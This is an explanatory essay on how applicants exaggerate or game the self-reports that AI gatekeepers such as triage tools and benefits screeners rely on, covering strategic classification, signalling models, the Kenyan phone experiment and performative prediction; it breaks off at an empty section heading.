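# How People Shape What They Tell AI Gatekeepers, and How Gatekeepers Should Respond

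## What AI gatekeepers decide and why people adjust what they tell them

An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that grants, refuses, ranks or routes requests for something scarce or conditional, such as a doctor's appointment or a welfare payment. Some gatekeepers decide alone, while others advise a human who decides. Either way, much of the information comes from the person making the request, who usually wants a particular answer. Applicants therefore have a reason to choose their words to get that answer, and whoever runs the system has to decide how much to believe them.

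Medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is the clearest example. England's National Health Service is adding an AI triage tool to its phone app. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, the tool adapts its questions to the patient's earlier answers. It then directs the patient to a service, such as a general practitioner, a pharmacy or an emergency department, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the app by April 2028.

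Benefits agencies use AI more often to look for problems in cases than to decide them. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in technology that analyses cases in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, and flags possible problems. A flag can determine whose case gets a second look, though it is not itself a refusal.

In insurance, a doctor often supplies the information on the patient's behalf. In January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. It covers more than a dozen procedures, and doctors who do not request approval in advance face a review before Medicare pays. Private companies do the reviewing. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid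 Services (CMS), invited them to use AI. A human clinician must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

Employers use software to screen job applicants. Qiu and Shan (2026), in *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, list automated hiring tools among systems that judge people on several criteria at once, often using information nobody can verify. A tool that ranks CVs, for example, relies on each candidate's own account of past jobs and skills.

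### What people supply, and how they shape it

A self-report is information about a person that the gatekeeper has only because that person, or someone acting for them, supplied it. An example is a pain score out of ten, which nobody checks in most settings. A costly signal is a message that is informative because it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it indicates. The usual example is a degree in a difficult subject. A verifiable fact is one that can be checked, such as a wage that appears in an employer's payroll records. Verification means checking a particular person's report against evidence that the person does not control, and it takes time or money.

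A single request can mix all of these. The paperwork CMS lists for a WISeR request includes laboratory or imaging results, the patient's treatment history, and a written rationale for why the treatment is medically necessary. A reviewer can confirm a scan with the clinic that made it, but the rationale is an argument that a doctor can write well or badly.

Even when a gatekeeper doesn't check what people say, they may have reasons not to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives three: an audit may catch and punish them, a convincing falsehood takes work, and many people dislike lying. One patient may feel guilty about inflating a pain score when another would not.

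Input shaping is choosing what to say, and how, in order to get a favourable decision. It covers a wide range of conduct. Take a patient with a sore back who is filling in a triage form:

- With emphasis, the patient opens with the worst night of the week.
- With omission, the patient leaves out that ordinary painkillers help.
- With exaggeration, a pain of 6 becomes an 8.
- With fabrication, the patient reports numbness in a leg that feels perfectly normal.

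Checking facts does not prevent the milder forms, because even if a gatekeeper has perfect records, applicants can still choose which true things to mention. Economists have a separate class of models, called verifiable disclosure, in which people cannot lie but can keep quiet. The standard result is that a sceptical listener can overcome this by treating silence as bad news, since anyone with good news would have shared it. This assumes that applicants know what the listener wants to hear about, but a patient who forgets to mention the leg may not know that it matters.

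Many wrong inputs are accidental. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes an application process full of confusion and accidental mistakes. Blake notes that SNAP payment errors, which include underpayments as well as overpayments, are largely unintentional. A mismatch between a form and a payroll record suggests that something is wrong, but it is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

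People can also change themselves, or their circumstances, to get a yes. Such a change is gaming if it raises the chance of a yes without changing the fact that ought to settle the decision, and improvement if it changes that fact too. For example, a candidate who learns to program in order to get a programming job has become a better candidate. Qiu and Shan's model describes pure gaming. Each person has true attributes, which only that person knows, and can present altered ones at a cost that grows with the size of the alteration. Passing is worth 1, so a person will accept a cost of up to 1 to pass. The test applies to the altered attributes, but whether the person is qualified depends on the true ones, which don't change. Work of this kind belongs to strategic classification, the study of what happens when people know something about a decision rule and alter their features, at a cost,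 to pass it.

Gaming does not require a false statement. Qiu and Shan give the example of European banks, which report one safety ratio monthly and another quarterly. Some banks sell liquid assets just before the quarter ends and then buy them back, which makes the quarterly ratio look better. Every figure they report is accurate on the day, and the practice is legal.

Whether an act counts as gaming or improvement depends on what the decision is for. Interview coaching improves a candidate for a sales job, because salespeople have to talk persuasively. The same coaching may be closer to gaming when the job is in a laboratory.

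### Why cheap talk and costly signals can inform

Economists call a message cheap talk if lying is free and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) explains when such messages are still worth listening to. In its model, a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. For example, suppose patients' severity is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The clinic wants care to match severity, but each patient wants the care suited to someone one point sicker. Patients can't credibly report exact numbers, because they would add a point, the clinic would learn to subtract it, and they would then add more. But they can credibly say "mild" for anything below 3 and "severe" for anything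 above. The clinic gives each group care for the average of its range, which is 1.5 for mild and 6.5 for severe. A patient at exactly 3 wants care for a 4, which is halfway between, and so has no reason to prefer either word. A patient at 2 wants care for a 3, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, and so does better by truthfully saying "mild". With these numbers, patients can credibly distinguish at most two ranges. If they wanted care for someone 2.5 points sicker, their messages would carry no information.

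Talk is therefore more informative when the two sides want similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when the two sides' interests are identical, and can convey nothing when they are directly opposed. The patient with a severity of 2 is honest because they don't want too much care. Many people making requests to gatekeepers have no such reason to be honest. If everyone wants the same cash payment, whatever their need, everyone sends whichever message gets it, and the agency learns nothing from the message.

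Costly signals, by contrast, do not require shared interests. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer facing two groups of workers it cannot tell apart, one with a productivity of 1 and the other with 2. A quantity *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker skips the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, that is, if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker gets it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, although education in this example makes nobody more productive. The sorting works because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, both groups would make the same choice, and the employer would learn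 nothing from it.

The more productive workers each spend between 0.5 and 1 on education to prove something that was already true of them. A rule's social burden is the average cost that people who deserve a yes must pay to get it. This burden can exceed the benefit of sorting even for the productive workers. If the groups are equal in size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone 1.5, which is more than the productive workers keep after paying for their education.

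Most self-reports fall between claims anyone can make without consequence and proof that is hard to produce, and Kartik's model covers these cases. A sender wants to seem a higher type than they are, but bigger lies place a greater burden on them. In the equilibria Kartik studies, nearly every sender exaggerates. The receiver knows this and discounts the claims, so the exaggeration doesn't systematically fool anyone. But a sender who told the plain truth would be underrated, because the receiver would discount that claim too.

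### Sixty patients and two cut-offs

An example shows how marking claims down can affect decisions when only some people exaggerate. Sixty patients ask a clinic for an urgent appointment and report their severity on a ten-point scale. Forty have a true severity of 5 or 6, which is not urgent, and twenty have a true severity of 7 or 8, which is urgent. In each group, half report honestly and half add two points.

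| Patients | True severity | Reported severity | Appointment with a cut-off of 7? | Appointment with a cut-off of 9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 not urgent, honest | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 | No | No |
| 20 not urgent, exaggerating | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 | Yes | No |
| 10 urgent, honest | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 | Yes | No |
| 10 urgent, exaggerating | 7 or 8 | 9 or 10 | Yes | Yes |

If the gatekeeper takes the reports at face value and uses a cut-off of 7, it admits all 20 urgent patients, but the other 20 appointments go to people who could have waited. If it raises the cut-off to 9, it admits nobody who could have waited, but it also refuses the 10 urgent patients who reported honestly and admits only the 10 who exaggerated.

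Raising the cut-off is a form of discounting, which means giving self-reports less weight, or requiring higher ones, because you expect people to exaggerate. The clinic would admit the same ten patients if it instead subtracted two points from every report and kept the cut-off at 7. If severities divide evenly within each row of the table, a compromise cut-off of 8 admits 15 urgent patients and 10 who are not urgent, but it still refuses five urgent patients, all of whom reported honestly. In Kartik's model, the receiver's correction is appropriate because nearly everyone exaggerates, but at the clinic it also applies to the half of patients who did not exaggerate.

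The clinic has trouble sorting only the thirty people who report a 7 or an 8. Ten of them are urgent cases reporting honestly and twenty are exaggerating, and the clinic cannot tell them apart by the number alone. A clinician who examined those thirty could sort all sixty patients correctly, if the clinic had the resources for thirty examinations.

The example also assumes that patients' behaviour stays the same, but real patients might change theirs. Suppose patients learn that they need a 9 to be seen, and the honest ones start adding two points as well. The cut-off of 9 would then admit all twenty urgent patients and nobody else, until the patients who are not urgent began adding three or four. The clinic's records would look excellent, even though every urgent patient would have had to exaggerate to get in. Performative prediction is the study of shifts like this one, in which deploying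 a predictive model changes the data it is supposed to predict.

### Four positions

People disagree about what the clinic should do. Some think it should expect exaggeration and set its cut-off for the reports patients will actually make. Others think it should judge a decision rule by how patients behave once they have adapted to it, not by how well the rule fits reports collected beforehand. A third group would have the clinic believe each patient unless a check on that patient contradicts the report, and spend its effort on checking instead of discounting everyone's reports. A fourth view is that patients can have legitimate reasons to adjust their answers, for instance when a crude question would otherwise hide a real need, so the clinic should not treat every adjusted answer as cheating.

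## The view that the decision rule should expect exaggeration

The designer of a gatekeeper usually starts with records of people who had little reason to shape their answers, and looks for patterns that predict who should be approved. Once decisions depend on the answers, people start to change what they say and the patterns weaken. Many computer scientists and economists think the designer should predict how people will change their answers, and choose a rule that will still be accurate when they do.

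*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home correlates strongly with success at school, so a model trained on ordinary families would rely on it. But books are cheap, and parents who knew that the school counted them could buy books that nobody reads. An admissions office that expected this could give the count less weight before admitting anyone.

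A designer who waits for gaming to show up in the data learns about it from wrong decisions, and in a clinic or a benefits office each wrong decision harms someone. In the example of the sixty patients, taking reports at face value also wasted half of the appointments. Hardt and colleagues point out that a designer who has already allowed for gaming can publish the rule, whereas a rule that works only while it is secret can leak.

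### Moving the cut-off

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between Jury, the decision-maker, and Contestant, who stands for the people being judged. Jury moves first by publishing a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Contestant sees the rule and may then change their features, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants its decisions to match the truth about people as they were before any changes. Contestant's payoff is the value of being accepted minus the cost of the change. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the first player commits to a move knowing that the second will see it and make the best reply.

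A person whom the rule already accepts has no reason to change. Anyone else looks for the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, and makes it if it costs less than acceptance is worth. Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so people will make the change if it costs less than 2. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the benefit is 1 instead. If each point of exaggeration costs *c*, adding *d* points costs *cd*, which is less than the benefit when *d* is below 1/*c*. People will therefore add up to 1/*c* points.

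Suppose a clinic wants to see everyone whose true severity is at least *t*. If it publishes *t* as the cut-off, everyone above *t* − 1/*c* can get in. If it publishes *t* + 1/*c* instead, only those above *t* can. With a cost of 0.5 per point, patients will add up to two points, so a clinic that wants the 7s and above should ask for a 9. A patient with a true 8 adds one point at a cost of 0.5 and comes out 0.5 ahead. A patient with a true 6 would need three points, at a cost of 1.5, so they won't exaggerate. For a patient at exactly 7, the cost and the gain are both 1, so the clinic should set the cut-off slightly below 9 to be sure of seeing them.

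The same cut-off of 9 turned away ten urgent patients in the example of the sixty, because those ten reported honestly. In Hardt and colleagues' game, nobody is honest when exaggerating would benefit them, so raising the cut-off turns away only the patients who are not urgent, who see that they can't reach a 9 and tell the truth. The decisions are perfectly accurate, but the urgent patients bear the social burden because they all have to exaggerate to be seen.

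Most gatekeepers look at more than one number, so the designer needs to know what it costs to move from any profile to any other. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when these costs are "separable". In the simplest version, every profile has a price, and moving to a more expensive one costs the difference, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Everyone who games the rule then moves to the cheapest profile it accepts. Only that profile's price matters, so the designer only has to choose a single cut-off price.

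*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises this assumption as unrealistic, because it implies that, of any two people, at least one could take on the other's profile without expense or effort. For example, if one nurse has long experience and poor test scores, and another has little experience and high scores, at least one of them would have to be able to acquire the other's record in this way.

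Without an assumption like this, the problem becomes much harder. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers rules that are only locally optimal, meaning roughly that no small change would improve them. Predicting how people will respond to a given rule can also be difficult. According to *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025), most research has stayed with linear rules, which add up weighted features, because people's best response to a linear rule can be calculated with a simple formula.

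Many AI gatekeepers are not linear, so their designers can't simply look up the right correction. In *Breaking the Gradient Barrier*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by using pre-trained language models to simulate both the applicants' changes and the decision-maker's adjustment. They report good results on financial and internet datasets.

### Giving the report less weight

Moving the cut-off is enough when everyone exaggerates by the same amount. If all patients add two points, the clinic can subtract two and lose no information. But some people are better at gaming than others, so a high report may come from a patient who is very sick or from one who is good at gaming. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) argue that in that case the decision-maker should give the report less weight than the data seem to justify, and commit to doing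 so.

Their model concerns amounts, such as the size of a payment, where *Strategic Classification* deals in yes or no. Imagine a benefits agency that wants each payment to match the claimant's true need. Need and gaming ability both vary from person to person. In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example the two traits are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1; setting both means to 0 keeps the algebra short. The agency multiplies each report by a weight *w*. The more weight a report carries, the more it pays to inflate it, so

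report = true value + *w* × gaming ability.

The payment is *w* times the report, or *w* × true value + *w*² × gaming ability. It therefore misses the true value by

(*w* − 1) × true value + *w*² × gaming ability.

Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives the expected squared error. The cross term vanishes because the traits are uncorrelated, which leaves

(*w* − 1)² + *w*⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in need, and the second is the error that gaming adds.

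| Weight on the report | How an agency might arrive at it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores reports and pays everyone the average | 1.00 |
| 1 | It trusts the pattern it found before anyone was gaming | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | It re-estimates the weight until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | It chooses the weight knowing how people will respond | 0.29 |

An agency that gives reports full weight does no better than one that ignores them. The best weight, *w*, solves 2*w*³ + *w* = 1, which gives about 0.59.

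A weight of 0.59 beats 0.68 because the weight affects what people report. When the weight is 0.68, a statistician who analysed the incoming reports would recommend 0.68, so the agency is already making the best use of its data. Frankel and Kartik explain that a small reduction from that point does almost no harm to the match between payments and data, but makes people game less. The agency gains more from the better reports than it loses from the slightly worse match.

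This policy is hard to maintain because it requires the agency to leave useful information unused. When the weight is 0.59, people game less, so the reports become more trustworthy and the statistician would recommend raising the weight to about 0.74. If the agency did this before anyone noticed, its error would fall to 0.26, but once people noticed and gamed more, the error would rise to 0.37. The policy therefore works only if the agency can keep the weight at 0.59 even when its own analysts recommend raising it.

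Frankel and Kartik think deliberately underusing data is easier for a decision-maker with market power, such as a dominant search engine or a government. A bank that underused credit data would lose out to competitors, so they expect a competitive market to end up at the equivalent of 0.68. By the same reasoning, a national health service with a single triage tool could keep the weight low more easily than one employer among many.

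In this example, allowing for gaming at all cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.32, and commitment cuts it by only another 0.03. Commitment can matter far more when the people with the lowest true values are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik show an extreme case in which the re-estimated weight is hardly better than ignoring reports, while the committed weight gives the right result for almost everyone.

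The best weight also depends on how easy gaming is. If the same incentive produced three times as much gaming, the best weight would fall to one third and the error would rise to 0.56. As gaming gets easier still, the best weight approaches zero. Moving the clinic's cut-off also stops working when gaming is very easy, because when *c* is tiny, 1/*c* is larger than the whole ten-point scale. Inflating a pain score is usually easy, so a designer who follows this advice would give the score little weight and rely more on information that is harder to shape. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about credit scores, which they think should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on current credit use, if the history is harder to manipulate.

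The advice does not always hold, and sometimes it reverses. An employer filling a sales job may value gaming ability itself. In the numerical example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the employer is trying to match, the employer should give the report more weight than re-estimation would suggest. A school that wants its exam to make pupils study may also have reason to give the result more weight. A government that cares about the effort people waste on gaming has a reason to lower the weight further. If people with low true values exaggerate most, but gaming is modest overall, reports bunch together, and the best weight can be above 1 to spread them out again.

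### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built rules of this kind and tested them on people who could earn money by gaming them. They know of no earlier work that did this. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they installed an app on 1,557 people's phones to record more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

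Kenyan lenders already use data like this to decide on small loans, and some borrowers have learned to exploit it. In one case the researchers cite from Bloomberg, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans themselves, so they instead offered weekly cash rewards of up to 1,000 shillings, about $10 at the time.

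In the control weeks the reward did not depend on what people did with their phones, so the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks the researchers paid people for a single behaviour chosen at random, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how much people changed each behaviour when paid to do so. By their estimates, the same payment per action would shift the number of texts people sent about fourteen times as much as the number of calls they made. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

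In the final stage, the app resembled a real gatekeeper. It might offer a participant up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were a high earner. Other versions rewarded people for looking intelligent or for matching some other target. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two rules. The first came from LASSO, a standard method that picks out the most predictive features and assumes that behaviour will stay as it was. The second, "strategy-robust" rule used the estimated costs of gaming to find the weights that would predict best after people had responded to the rule. Some participants saw the formula and had a calculator for trying out different behaviours, while others learned only what the app was meant to guess.

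In the standard rule for income, each call made added 0.63 cents to the payment, each text sent took away 0.40 cents, and each text received added 0.07 cents. The robust rule still added 0.54 cents per call but took away only 0.11 cents per text sent. It also replaced the amount added for texts received with a deduction of 0.12 cents for evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

The researchers measured error as the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid and what it would have paid if it had known the person's true characteristic. The errors for all targets combined were as follows.

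| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Publishing the robust version instead would result in an error only 9.3% above that of the standard rule kept secret. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the robust approach cut the error added by publishing by 59%, though the uncertainty is large, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points on the 9.3% figure.

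When participants could see the rule, the robust version's error was 11% lower, a statistically significant difference. This result depends on pooling the targets. For income alone, the difference was well within the range of chance. When participants couldn't see the rule, the robust version's error was 2% lower, which might be chance. The case for expecting exaggeration is therefore much stronger for a gatekeeper whose rule people know. Participants who had to guess what the app rewarded often guessed wrong, and about 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against the rule. Among those who saw the formula, about 75% went in the direction it rewarded, although most individual estimates were imprecise.

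The experiment compared two weak predictors, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence. It also tested recorded behaviour, which is harder to fake than a statement. A participant who wanted to look richer had to make calls, whereas someone filling in a form only has to tick a different box.

There is some evidence that people do change their answers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), an early version of the Kenyan paper, cites a study from Indonesia in which researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer. This is a good reason to expect some misreporting, but it doesn't show whether a corrected rule would identify the poor more accurately.

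### When nobody knows what gaming costs

The clinic's correction depends on *c*, which clinics do not know. Suppose the clinic assumes a cost of 0.5 per point and asks for a 9. If that estimate is too high and the true cost is 0.25, patients can add up to four points, and people with a true 6 get in when they shouldn't. If the estimate is too low and the true cost is 1, patients can add only one point, and the clinic refuses everyone with a true 7, even though they deserve a yes.

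One reply is that a rough guess about gaming may still work better than assuming that nobody games. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They based the cost of gaming on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message, for example by removing a link to malware. They then tested the rule with incorrect costs and with spammers who gamed more or less than the theory predicted. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. Hybrids of the two rules often combined good accuracy with good resistance to gaming. These results are encouraging, although mistakes are more serious in a clinic than in a spam filter.

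A designer can also ask people how others would change their behavior. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 171 people, including academics, staff at the Busara Center and online workers, about how Kenyans would change their phone use if paid to. The answers correlated only loosely (0.30) with the costs measured in the experiment. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate how well rules built from the survey alone would perform once published. For income, the predicted error fell from 3.88 to 3.64, most of the way to the 3.59 that the measured costs would achieve. For intelligence, the survey brought no improvement.

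Experiments give better estimates, and they may not need to follow the same people for weeks. When the researchers kept only one randomly chosen incentive week per person, they got almost the same average costs as from the full data, which matters for gatekeepers whose applicants apply only once. But someone still has to vary the incentives at random. A lender could do this by changing its offers slightly, but a clinic would have to vary which answers earn an urgent appointment, and an ethics committee would probably not agree to that.

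### When people do not respond as the model predicts

The second objection is that people may not find their best reply. Both models assume that they understand the rule and weigh drawbacks against benefits correctly. In a user study reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found that participants tended to underrate the feature that mattered most and overrate the one that mattered least. The bias got worse as the rule used more features or weighted them more unequally.

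People who misread a rule may stop short of the cut-off because they think it is closer than it is, or do more than they need to. They may also give up when they could have passed, or make an effort that was never going to be enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that these mistakes can hurt the decision-maker. If qualified people tend to fall short and unqualified people tend to overshoot, the resulting decisions are worse than if everyone had gamed the rule perfectly.

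*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. It uses three findings from the theory: people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give small probabilities too much weight. A rule that assumes people will game it rationally can then fail in two ways. In "over-defense", the designer raises the cut-off to counter gaming that never happens, and the rule rejects qualified people who had not changed their features. In "under-defense", people exaggerate more than a rational person would, and some unqualified people pass the cut-off.

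Loss aversion alone can change the clinic's best cut-off. Suppose each point of exaggeration causes a patient a loss of 0.5, but patients feel it as a loss of 1. They will then add at most one point, instead of the two points expected under the rational model. To see patients whose true score is 7 or above, the clinic should now set its cut-off at 8, because a cut-off of 9 would exclude every patient with a true 7.

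Lv and colleagues propose that the designer predict how people with these biases will respond, and train the rule against that response. Their method performed well across different patterns of bias in tests on synthetic and real-world datasets. So the objection does not defeat the view, because a designer can plan for whatever exaggeration people actually produce. But it does make the designer's job harder. Besides how hard the rule is to game, the designer now needs to know how strongly people dislike losses, what outcome they regard as normal, and how they misjudge their chances.

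In the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues' model correctly predicted that the robust rules would do better than the standard ones, but it greatly overstated how badly the standard rules would do. It predicted that publishing the standard rules would raise their error to 7.78, but the actual error was 4.64. For the robust rules it predicted 4.02, close to the actual 4.13. Its predictions also depended on how much unexplained variation in gaming ability the researchers assumed. When they assumed none, the model predicted errors no better than the assumption that nobody games, and when they assumed too much, it did worse.

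A designer who predicts everyone's behaviour correctly still has to decide which mistakes matter most. Suppose the clinic knows exactly how the sixty patients report, and their behaviour stays the same. Cut-offs of 7, 8 and 9 produce 20, 15 and 10 mistakes, so a clinic that counted all mistakes equally would choose 9. But the 10 mistakes at that cut-off are all refusals of urgent patients, while the 20 at a cut-off of 7 are all unnecessary appointments. If the clinic thinks refusing an urgent patient is more than twice as bad as giving an unnecessary appointment, the best of the three cut-offs is 7, which takes the reports at face value even though the clinic expects exaggeration.

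## The view that a rule should be judged by the behaviour it produces

The designers in the previous section try to predict gaming and correct for it in advance. Others judge a rule by what happens once people have adapted to it, including how accurate the decisions are and whether the things people did to get approved were worth doing.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work because a published forecast changes what people do. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found a partial answer. If the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, then some forecast will come true when announced, because the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast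 of 1. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), accurate predictions of social events are always possible but often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a pupil will drop out might come true because the school gave up on the pupil.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought this idea into machine learning in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Their framework centres on the distribution map, *D*(*θ*), where *θ* is the settings of a rule, such as the weight it gives to a report, and *D*(*θ*) is the data people produce under that rule. The map doesn't specify why the data change (people might exaggerate, study or stop applying), so the framework includes strategic classification as a special case.

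Write Risk(*θ*, *D*) for the average error of rule *θ* on data *D*. A rule's performative risk is its error on the data that it produces itself, Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)). An optimal rule has the lowest performative risk of all. A stable rule, *θ*ₛ, meets a weaker condition:

Risk(*θ*ₛ, *D*(*θ*ₛ)) ≤ Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*ₛ)) for every other rule *θ*.

No other rule would do better on the data that a stable rule produces. But another rule would have produced different data, and might have done better on those. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers for this reason. An agency can check whether its rule is stable by refitting it to current records, but this doesn't establish whether the rule is optimal, because the records don't show how people would behave under rules the agency has never tried.

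For the benefits agency in the previous section, the stable weight of 0.68 gives an error of 0.32, while the optimal weight of 0.59 gives an error of 0.29.

### What happens when an agency simply retrains

When a deployed model becomes less accurate, the usual remedy is to collect recent data and fit the model again. In the agency's case, the effect of doing this is easy to calculate. True need has a variance of 1, and under a weight of *w* gaming adds *w*² to the variance of the reports. The weight that best fits the new reports is therefore

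new weight = 1/(1 + *w*²).

The agency starts with a weight of 1, which it estimated before anyone was gaming, and retrains each time people have adapted.

| Times retrained | Weight in force | Expected squared error after people adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Many | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The weight swings because each refit responds to the behaviour that the last weight produced. At a weight of 0.50, people do little to game their reports, so the reports look trustworthy and the refit raises the weight to 0.80. People then game their reports more, and the next refit lowers the weight again.

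This is a fairly good result for simple retraining, which removes about two thirds of the error without anyone at the agency having to know how hard gaming is or why people do it. The third refit gives a weight of 0.61, which is almost as good as the optimum, but the agency then abandons it because a higher weight fits the latest reports better. Retraining alone won't correct this, but an agency that kept a log of how each rule performed after people had adapted could go back to 0.61 and stay there.

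### When retraining does not settle

Perdomo and his co-authors proved that retraining converges to a single stable rule under conditions that involve three quantities:

- The sensitivity, *ε*, limits how much people respond. If the rule's settings move by some distance, the data move by at most *ε* times that distance.
- The strong convexity of the error, *γ*, measures how sharply the error rises as a rule moves away from the one that fits best.
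- The smoothness, *β*, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error.

Retraining converges if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. In other words, people's response to a change in the rule has to be weak compared with how firmly the data pin down the best-fitting rule. Each refit then multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so after *k* refits

distance ≤ (*εβ*/*γ*)ᵏ × starting distance.

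If the ratio is 0.5, ten refits reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. The agency's weight behaves similarly. Near 0.68, each refit overshoots the stable weight but leaves a distance about 64% as large as the one before.

Retraining can fail badly if people respond more strongly. Suppose the same incentive produces three times as much gaming, so that the formula becomes 1/(1 + 9*w*²). Starting from 1, retraining gives weights of 0.10, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.89, and eventually alternates between 0.87, with an error of 5.2, and 0.13, with an error of 0.76. At the higher weight, the agency's error is about five times as large as if it ignored the reports and paid everyone the average. Retraining from 1 never reaches the stable weight of 0.40, which has an error of 0.60.

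Sometimes there is no stable rule to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example in which a model has to predict a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Each refit moves the prediction to the opposite end, so it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Jumps like this are common when an institution acts on a cut-off. In the paper's real case, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that level.

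In the clinic where every patient exaggerates when it helps them, a cut-off just under 9 sorted everyone correctly, because only the true 7s and 8s raised their reports to 9. But the clinic's records then contain no reports of 7 or 8, so any cut-off between 6 and 9 fits them perfectly. If a retrained model sets the cut-off midway, at 7.5, patients with a true 6 can get in by adding a point and a half. The old cut-off was stable in the formal sense, since no other fitted the records better, but others fitted them just as well, so retraining gave the clinic no reason to keep it.

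Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when everyone games a rule rationally, retraining converges to a stable rule under natural assumptions about costs. If even a small share of people, such as honest patients, do not game it, a stable rule may no longer exist.

A better search method is unlikely to solve this in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that once *εβ*/*γ* is above 1 by more than a tiny margin, finding a stable rule is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even when the loss is squared error and the population's response is a linear function of the rule.

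Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by using many models instead of a single rule. The institution retrains on all the data it has ever collected, saves every model this produces, and picks one at random for each decision. On average over these random picks, no single model would have done noticeably better on the resulting data. They prove this without assuming anything about how strongly or smoothly people respond. In the agency's difficult case, pooling the data helps even without the random picks. Instead of alternating, the weights go from 1 to 0.10, 0.18, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.32, then rise slowly towards the stable 0.40.

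Random picks are harder to accept in a clinic than in a traffic app, because two patients with identical symptoms could get different answers. The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the particular model that judges them. An applicant who fills in a form before a model is picked can only respond to the mixture, and may behave differently as a result. Every model in the mixture also has to be tried on real people. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses the last problem by looking for stable mixtures that require few deployments.

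### Outcomes the gatekeeper never sees

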